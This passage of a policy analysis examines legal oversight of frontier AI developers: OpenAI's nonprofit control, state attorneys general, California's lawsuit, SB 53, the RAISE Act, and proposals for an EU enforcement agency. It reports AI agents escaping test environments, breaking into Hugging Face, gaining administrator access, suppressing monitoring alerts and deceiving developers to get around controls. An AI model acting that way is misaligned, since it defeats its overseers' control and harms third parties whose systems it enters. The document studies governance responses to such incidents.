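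Delaware's announcement contains most of the same commitments, but it gives no number of days for the "advance notice" of significant governance changes and does not mention regular meetings. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats the 21 days' notice and the meetings as owed to both states.

### What the terms allow in practice

Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, but other shareholders can take part in removing them. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Those shareholders could not choose the replacements, but they could push out a director they thought too cautious. Some early accounts, including Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*,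 incorrectly reported that only the Foundation could remove directors.

Class N shares also let the Foundation block some decisions. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, merge or sell major assets, create most new kinds of voting shares, or weaken the Class N rights.

The duty to consider only the mission is unusual, because a PBC's directors normally have to balance its purpose against shareholders' interests. When OpenAI's directors decide whether a model is safe to release, they must not consider the sales they would lose to a rival by waiting, although they may consider lost sales when they set the model's price. The boundary between these two kinds of decision is important, but OpenAI has not publicly explained where it lies.

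The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", so it can examine models still in development, which the AI Act may not cover. The memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases, but the committee can also require "mitigation measures", which could presumably include stopping a dangerous test. The extent of its authority depends largely on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

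Suppose the committee approved a model that Bonta considered dangerous. He could ask the committee for its reasons at the next meeting or subpoena evidence. To stop the release, he would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors had broken their duties, for instance by letting revenue influence them or by not reading the test results. After *Oberly v. Kirby*, it would not be enough to show that he would have weighed the risks differently. Unless the court acted quickly, the model would be on sale before it ruled.

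The 21-day notice period has a similar weakness. It applies to a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, a loss of Class N rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The period starts only when the notice contains all the material facts, and the AG can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but three weeks is still short compared with the year Delaware needed for its first review.

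California has another advantage because Bonta's promise not to object was conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. He also reserved all his rights. If OpenAI withheld something important, he could argue that the promise no longer held.

### The first year

When the restructuring took effect, the two boards were identical except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards.

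The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the deal published that October, counts two independent members on the Foundation's 11-member board and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

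The criticism is fair, because the Foundation's main power is to replace the PBC's directors, and nine of the 11 people who hold that power would have to replace themselves or their colleagues. The directors' duty to the mission gives the AGs grounds to sue if directors favour investors, but it is hard to prove why a director voted a certain way when the same person legitimately considers profits at another meeting. Christiano's appointment adds a second person without that conflict, though the memorandum does not require the new director to sit on the safety committee.

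Critics also doubt that the rest of the board is independent in the ordinary sense. The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are important OpenAI customers. The *Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the memorandum, with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, another director and OpenAI's president had personal stakes.

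The best evidence that the arrangement works comes from Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay of a model twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. If so, the committee has some real authority over releases. But Kolter's account does not show which models it delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it intervened when the risk was greatest.

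The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face raised doubts about how much the committee knows. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to help it supervise the PBC, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grants. The memorandum would let the Foundation fix this, because the PBC must provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree.

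OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written rules for release decisions, also predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. After the break-in, OpenAI promised to update the framework.

The PBC also adopted the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. An attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". The promise has moral weight but probably little legal force. It is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it binds the company.

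The memorandum defines OpenAI's mission by the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere would not by itself breach the agreement. The *Report Card* therefore goes too far when it accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission because a mission statement no longer includes the word.

OpenAI says its structure does what the company promised. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote when the restructuring closed that "the nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit". Five months earlier, in its letter to California, OpenAI had said that it was fully compliant with its legal obligations and would remain so. On the published evidence, it has kept its specific promises about who sits on the boards. Whether the directors put the mission first is much harder to check because the records that would show it are mostly private.

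### The subpoenas

The attorneys general are in a better position to see those records. Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI by July, according to Bracy and Aguilar's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). In September the office opened an investigation of the break-in, and around the start of October it subpoenaed details of OpenAI's model security, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

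Delaware has also served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, as Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. It is not clear which legal power the state used, which documents it wants or which OpenAI entity must produce them. News of the subpoena came a year after Jennings let the restructuring go ahead, but the timing does not establish that the subpoena is a test of the October 2025 commitments.

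Jennings may have issued the subpoena as representative of the charity's beneficiaries. If so, she could ask what the Foundation's directors knew about the escaped agents and whether the safety committee did its job, which could lead to a lawsuit against the directors. But Delaware's AG also enforces consumer law and has a general power to subpoena evidence on matters of public safety. An investigation under those powers could question the PBC's engineers directly and would not depend on nonprofit control. The subpoena therefore shows that Delaware is investigating OpenAI, but it is not yet evidence that charity supervision works.

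### What would end this authority

The attorneys general would lose the most power if the Foundation gave up its Class N shares, which only its board can decide to do. They would still supervise the Foundation and its money, but they would have much less influence over the PBC's conduct. Some protections might survive for a time, because the safety committee's contract and the duty to consider only the mission do not expressly depend on the shares, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

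The Foundation would presumably have to give notice before giving up the shares, since doing so would change who controls the PBC. The AGs could then ask a court to stop it. They would have a strong case, because the Foundation, as a charity, would have to explain how giving away control of the technology at the centre of its mission advanced that mission.

The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors if it sold its ordinary shares. Bracy and Aguilar note that it could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. Its control would be weaker, however. Assuming one vote per share and a threshold of two-thirds of all votes, the other shareholders now need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If the Foundation sold its whole stake, they would need only 67%.

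If OpenAI moved its headquarters out of California, the state's charity law would still apply as long as the Foundation did business or held assets there, and the San Francisco court would keep its role. The memorandum allows a move if the Foundation's board thinks it serves the mission. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), OpenAI committed to staying in the state, and Altman said publicly that it would not threaten to leave if sued. Obsolete notes that OpenAI executives had been telling journalists something different.

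Delaware's authority, by contrast, depends on the Foundation being incorporated there, so Delaware could lose it if the Foundation became, say, a Texas nonprofit. The California notice list covers the headquarters location but not the Foundation's state of incorporation, although Delaware could argue that reincorporating elsewhere is a significant change that requires notice.

OpenAI filed for an initial public offering in June 2026 (Condon 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The offering would not cancel the Class N rights, but it would probably reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary shares. If its stake fell to 20%, the other shareholders would need 83% of their votes to remove a director instead of 90%. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the offering.

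The Foundation itself would gain financially from a higher share price. Its stake was worth almost $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the PBC's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. An offering would also bring disclosure. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain the risks of its structure to investors, including what "safety and security decisions" means, and a clear answer would help the AGs too.

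### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, looks similar to the OpenAI Foundation but has a different legal basis. When announcing the trust in 2023, Anthropic called it a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim and has no named beneficiaries. Anthropic itself, and groups of stockholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough, could enforce the trust's terms, but Anthropic did not give that role to an attorney general.

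An attorney general might argue that Anthropic's trust is legally charitable, and so subject to state supervision, because its aim is the long-term benefit of humanity. No attorney general is known to have tried this. The trustees would have a good defense if the trust's terms made it a private arrangement for governing a business. Even a successful argument would give the attorney general authority over the trustees, not over Anthropic's engineers.

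Being a PBC does not fill the gap. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so Anthropic's planned offering would let many more investors sue. But investors are unlikely to sue a company for favoring profit, because they benefit from it. Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI's original plan would also have left only shareholders able to act if the PBC ignored its mission.

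Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation with no stated public mission for an attorney general (AG) to protect. Delaware's AG can ask a court to revoke any corporation's charter for abuse of its powers, but this remedy is meant for extreme misconduct and doesn't give the AG a right to regular meetings, advance notice or a say in who runs the safety committee.

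## Which US authorities can act whatever the company's structure?

State attorneys general can sue any AI developer under general laws on business practices and public nuisance, whoever owns it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta used these laws to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models that add up the revenue of a whole corporate group. The federal government has no dedicated supervisor for AI models, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the SEC have authority over part of what developers do.

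### California's complaint

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the state's civil code, which lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a public nuisance as interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people.

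In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The state calls this deceptive because OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

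OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The lawsuit gives the state stronger powers, because it can now question witnesses under oath and ask a judge to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence.

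The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, surrender any profits from the violations and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Penalties would be $400,000 if it counted 80 loss-of-control incidents against both defendants, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users instead.

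OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major developer has identified, and cited the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but that fact does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

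The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 an Orange County judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers because the local governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knew of the danger resembles the paint case, but much of the harm in the OpenAI complaint is a future risk, while the paint was already in people's homes.

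If the claim succeeds, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models in San Francisco before it sells them anywhere. The European Commission could not directly order that under the AI Act, even if it won the argument about the research exemption.

### What naming the Foundation adds

Neither law requires a charitable parent, so Bonta could bring the same claims against Anthropic or Google, or against SpaceX if its conduct affected Californians. Naming the Foundation adds a defendant, but the state's authority does not depend on it.

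Naming the Foundation as a second defendant could double the civil penalties if the state proves that both defendants committed each violation. It could also make a court order more effective. If a judge found the Foundation liable, the order might bar dangerous tests without prior approval from its safety committee, a condition the attorney general cannot demand under the 2025 memorandum.

The state must first show what the Foundation itself did wrong, because a parent is not automatically liable for its subsidiary. The complaint's introduction calls both defendants "OpenAI" and does not separate their roles. The two boards share most of their directors, which may help the state prove what the Foundation knew. But courts generally presume that someone who sits on two boards acts for each company separately.

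A large penalty would also be awkward for Bonta. His office is supposed to protect charitable assets, and the Foundation would have to pay from funds meant for its mission. It would make more sense to seek orders against the Foundation and money from the PBC.

The complaint does not name OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which probably trains OpenAI's models, but it lists 100 unidentified defendants. This common practice in California lets a plaintiff add companies or people later, so the state can start its case without knowing which OpenAI entity ran the tests.

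### Investigations and suits by other states

Florida brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2026, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The defendants are five OpenAI entities, including the Foundation, and Sam Altman personally. Florida is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law.

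Later that month, 42 attorneys general opened a joint investigation of OpenAI. New York served a subpoena for records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and the company's models and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. The state lawsuits allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others, as Boone reports. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

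These consumer cases all concern a product already in use. California's complaint goes further by covering models that OpenAI was still testing. Other states have started asking about those tests too. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint letter, written after the security breach, in which states warned that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

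States can act under general laws without waiting for new legislation. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, while the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers in December. But a lawsuit only starts a case, and a developer cannot easily predict what testing standard a judge will consider adequate. Different state courts might also impose different conditions on the same chatbot.

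### The state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give developers more specific duties. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

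The table compares the enacted text of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) with the final RAISE text published by the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
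| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general. The new office can also fine developers over ownership statements |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
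| Time to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Ownership statement | Not required | Every two years, and after certain changes |

Both laws require a "large frontier developer" to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model.

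It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These duties can therefore cover a model that the developer never sells, while the AI Act may not. But the summaries are confidential, and neither law expressly lets officials test the model themselves or block its release.

SB 53 requires developers to report only certain incidents. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm that results from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit does not count.

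Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The attack is not known to have injured anyone, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is far from $1 billion in damage. A lawyer might argue that escaping from a test environment counts as deceiving the developer. That argument would be easier to make about an incident OpenAI reported in October, in which agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

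Legislators chose these limits through amendments that narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

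Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, even when the developer has nothing to report. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments covering loss of control but did not publish them for its Astra models. If that is right, OpenAI could owe up to $1 million for each violation. But in such a case SB 53 provides only for penalties, not for an order to change the company's tests. This may be one reason the title page of California's complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

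Supporters see the laws as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have much of the technical knowledge and should design their own safeguards, while the state checks their claims. They also think California must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. The July break-in supports this, because it was the year's best-known loss of control and a reporting system meant to gather evidence did not clearly require anyone to report it.

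### Adding up a group's revenue

A developer counts as large if it "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same controlling owner. New York uses the same definition.

Suppose Larch AI, the hypothetical developer, is still fairly small and has split its business among three companies under common control. All figures are revenue from outside customers.

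| Company | Role | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Larch Research | Trains the models | $30 million |
| Larch Sales | Sells the chatbot in the US | $330 million |
| Larch Dublin | Sells the chatbot in Europe | $190 million |
| Total | | $550 million |

None of the three would be large on its own, but together they exceed the threshold by $50 million, so Larch Research must publish and follow a framework. Unlike the provider under the AI Act, the responsible company is the one that trained the model or began its training, so Larch could not transfer the duty to Dublin by filling in a form. To escape the rule, Larch would have to give up control of a business rather than just reorganise it. For example, if it sold control of its Dublin business to an unrelated company, the total would fall to $360 million and Larch Research would no longer be large.

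The rule also counts owners' revenue, so a small developer becomes large once a company with more than $500 million in revenue takes control of it. The law firm Steptoe suggests in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that affiliates might include major investors. This should be true only of investors with control, a term neither law defines.

The penalties apply only if the group is large enough, but they do not increase with its size. If Larch Research failed to report three incidents, it would face at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, or $10 million in total. That maximum would be the same if the group's turnover later grew to €40 billion, although the AI Act might then allow a fine of €1.2 billion.

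The affiliate rule may leave one gap, because it applies to revenue but not to computing power. Suppose Larch Research used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and a sister company used another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The finished model would pass the threshold of 10²⁶, but each company could argue that it had used too little computing power to be a frontier developer. A California court would probably be sceptical of that argument, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally and counts later training together with the original run.

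New York will also require large developers to file an ownership statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A private company must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, while a publicly traded company only has to list those with at least 50%. OpenAI's statement would include the Foundation's 26% stake while OpenAI is private, but might omit it after a public offering. Regulators could still find the stake in securities filings. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

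### Federal agencies and Congress

The FTC has the broadest federal authority over AI products. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and can demand records from companies. In 2023 it asked OpenAI about the company's data security and about false statements ChatGPT made about people. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

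The FTC's authority over corporations covers those that operate for their own profit or that of their members. A genuine charity is generally exempt, so the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, could contest the FTC's jurisdiction over it. The FTC could still act against OpenAI Group PBC and its subsidiaries, which run the business. The parent's nonprofit status also gives state attorneys general an extra power.

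The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It first obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. That procedure suits false advertising better than a dangerous test that might never happen again.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more relevant expertise. It tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers, but it has no general power to demand a model or stop its release. The department's risk management framework is also voluntary. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes the framework as the main federal reference point as of October.

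A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set binding standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The penalty for a five-day violation could exceed the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

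Congress could also weaken state supervision without replacing it. A House discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years but leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. The draft would threaten most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act but might not affect the consumer suits over ChatGPT. California's complaint is harder to classify because it applies a general law to the development of models.

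The draft was still a proposal in October, and Congress is not known to have overridden the state laws since. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

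### What a public offering adds

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted plans to the SEC for a public offering, a week after Anthropic did the same, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. A confidential submission lets the SEC's staff ask for changes before the public sees the document. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

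A registration statement has to describe the main risks of investing in the company and any important lawsuits. OpenAI would therefore have to address California's complaint and the consumer suits if they could affect the company's value. Its accounts have to cover the whole group, so it could not leave out a large liability just because the liability belonged to a subsidiary. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue if the statement is misleading on an important point, which gives a company a strong reason to be candid.

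Anthropic's registration statement is already public. The SEC can require it to describe the directors' duties completely but cannot tell the directors how much weight to give safety.

A listed developer must report regularly to the SEC. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, it must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The rules mainly concern threats to the company's own systems and information. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. A listed developer might have to disclose such an incident. An attack on another company's systems would not fit the rules' definition of a cybersecurity incident as easily, even if it did more harm.

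A developer can satisfy securities law by warning investors that its models might escape and cause serious damage. If the warning is accurate and complete, the SEC has no power to require a safer test environment. Investors might demand one to protect the value of their shares, but they might also prefer an earlier release.

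## What does the data protection record imply for the design of AI oversight?

Ireland's DPC led the GDPR cases against most large technology companies, and those cases took years. Its slowness as lead authority held up enforcement across Europe. But the DPC was also slow in purely Irish cases, so its role as sole lead probably did not cause most of the delay. The record therefore only partly supports the inference that a single supervisor of frontier developers would be just as slow.

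### How well the comparison fits

Like the DPC, an AI supervisor would oversee a handful of companies that can outspend it and keep a case in court for years. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that Google's challenge to an EU fine over its shopping service lasted more than seven years, and that the conduct it was fined for continued throughout.

Like Ireland, the Commission has economic interests at stake when it regulates technology companies. It enforces the AI Act while negotiating trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites media reports that the EU's trade commissioner lobbied in 2025 to delay an antitrust penalty against Google for fear of upsetting a trade truce.

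It is less clear that such pressure has slowed enforcement overall. The Italian research institute IAI counted documents connected with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest online platforms, and found that the monthly number rose by about 18% after President Trump took office in January 2025. But the number of documents can rise even while difficult decisions are delayed.

The DMA is a useful guide to the Commission's speed because no other authority can impose penalties under it. The Commission opened its investigations of Google in March 2024 and imposed fines 28 months later, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). It took about a year to fine Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, penalties that CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) cites as a sign of "regulatory teeth". The DPC's five major cases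 took 32 to 77 months.

An AI supervisor's work would also differ from a data protection authority's. Zenner and Koomen estimate that 10 to 14 companies would need supervision for general-purpose models and data processing, whereas the DPC handles thousands of cases a year. Data protection cases often start when someone complains about what a company has already done. The AI Act requires developers to assess some risks before release, so its enforcer can start earlier.

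The AI Office can also test a model directly, which may be quicker than working out how Chinese law affects TikTok's data. But testing takes scarce expertise, and the results can go out of date when the developer changes the model.

A single AI supervisor could therefore be faster than the DPC. But even a decision within a year, which would be quick for a major GDPR case, might come after the developer had replaced the model. AI oversight depends less on how fast the supervisor decides than on how early it hears of a danger and who else can act if it does nothing.

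### A central EU enforcement agency

Zenner and Koomen want to turn an existing EU body that manages spending programmes for health and digital technology into a Digital Enforcement Agency. The agency would investigate, inspect and fine companies under the AI Act, the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission would still make policy and decide which companies and models fall under the strictest rules.

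Teams of agency staff and national officials would supervise each company, and an executive board would take the final decisions. Under the GDPR, the agency would step in only after the European Commission had formally found that national enforcement had broken down. It would therefore give people another route when a lead authority stalls, without replacing Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

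The proposal mainly addresses political pressure. The Commission could no longer trade away a fine that it had no power to stop. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) makes the same argument with a simple game-theory model, in which threatening tariffs makes sense for the US government only if the politicians it threatens can stop enforcement.

Independence would not by itself make the agency fast. Demková and De Gregorio (2025) point out in *The Looming Enforcement Crisis in European Digital Policy* that EU law already requires data protection authorities to be completely independent. The DPC was slow anyway. The agency's funding may matter more. It would come from budget lines the Commission could not cut on its own and from fees paid by the companies the agency supervised. The plan calls for 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from Commission teams,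 though that figure counts posts the Commission has planned but not yet filled.

Some of the paper's evidence about Ireland is also dated. Its claim that 99.93% of complaints to the DPC end without a substantive decision comes from a 2021 noyb article. It says the DPC had never completed an inquiry into Google, but the DPC fined Google later in the month the paper came out.

Bruegel supports an independent agency for the DSA but not yet for the AI Act, because the rules on AI are still changing and moving oversight to an agency would take expertise away from the officials who draft them. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant rules will have been in force for two years by 2028, when the EU's next long-term budget begins. Their reply is weak because legislators amended the Act this year and the models will keep changing.

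EU law probably permits the agency, despite the Meroni doctrine. This doctrine, which dates from a 1958 court ruling, bars EU institutions from delegating wide policy discretion to an agency. The EU's highest court relaxed it in 2014, allowing agencies some discretion within precise limits, and the EU has since created an anti-money-laundering authority that can fine banks. But Bruegel expects a similar body to take three or four years to set up, so one founded in 2028 might not be ready until 2031 or 2032.

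### Deadlines for the regulator

The new procedural regulation will set time limits for GDPR cases, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Zenner and Koomen would give the agency they propose a deadline for every stage of a case, from opening to final decision.

If the agency missed a deadline, it would have to notify an independent oversight board. If it still had not acted after a further fixed period, the case would go to a board of appeal, which could set a binding completion date or refer an unjustified delay to the EU's General Court. The GDPR regulation sets much weaker consequences for missed deadlines.

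The Google case shows why every stage needs a deadline. The Commission sent Google its preliminary findings within a year but took another 16 months to reach a decision, so a time limit on preliminary findings alone would have made no difference.

An understaffed regulator might meet its deadlines by dropping difficult cases or skipping necessary work, such as the analysis of fault missing from Luxembourg's decision against Amazon. Extensions for complex cases reduce this risk, but a company can make its own case more complex by sending thousands of documents.

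For a dangerous model, a short deadline for deciding on temporary measures would be more useful. The EDPB already has to decide urgent data protection disputes within two weeks. An AI supervisor could have the same two weeks to decide whether to restrict a model, and then investigate properly while the restriction was in place. The supervisor would sometimes restrict a harmless model, so the developer would need a quick appeal.

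### Fixing competence when the conduct happens

Italy's Garante lost its ChatGPT case because OpenAI gained an Irish establishment before the final decision. The law could give each case to the authority that was competent when the conduct took place, and let it keep the case even if the company later moved. A new lead authority would handle only later conduct. Companies would then gain nothing by delaying their answers until a subsidiary was ready.

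The EDPB's current rule makes decisions easier to enforce, but the Irish authority could help collect an Italian fine without taking over the investigation. The Italian authority had also gathered the evidence and questioned the company, and another authority might have to repeat that work.

Breaches that continue after a move are harder to assign. If Larch AI, the hypothetical developer, opened a Dublin office halfway through a year of unlawful training, a strict rule would split the case between Italy and Ireland. The authority that opened the case could instead keep all of it up to a fixed date, such as the day it sent the company its allegations. If a dozen authorities had opened cases before the move, they would also need to choose one to lead.

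The first authority can do little with a case it keeps if the evidence moves out of its reach. In April 1990 the Bank of England allowed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) to move its headquarters, officers and records from London to Abu Dhabi. According to *The Regulators*, part of a US Senate subcommittee's report on the bank, Abu Dhabi then withheld the records from British and American investigators. A rule for AI developers should therefore also require them to preserve test logs and copies of the model, and to keep both available to the first authority.

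This change would matter less under the AI Act, where a move does not change a model developer's supervisor.

### Regulating the whole group

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should regulate large developers rather than particular models. For example, it could cover any entity that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. The developer's duties would then cover all its frontier AI work, including security, internal use of models and checks on its staff.

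They distrust thresholds based on training compute because capability no longer depends as closely on it. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, for instance, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but probably used far less compute than the threshold in a 2024 California bill. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data.

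The proposal would help most with unreleased models. A developer would have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found dangerous new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using, and would have to report major decisions between disclosures. These duties would apply whether or not the model was "on the market", a question that now makes it unclear how the AI Act applies to the July break-ins.

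A developer could avoid the rule by splitting its spending among several companies. Suppose Larch's companies in San Francisco, London and Dublin spend $600 million, $300 million and $200 million. The group spends $1.1 billion in total, but the sample clause refers to "an individual or entity", and none of the three companies spends enough to qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements, for example by using the common control tests of banking law, and that evasion by so few companies would be easy to spot. It would be safer for the statute to count the whole group's spending, as California and New York do for revenue.

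Their proposal would also not cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers need separate rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

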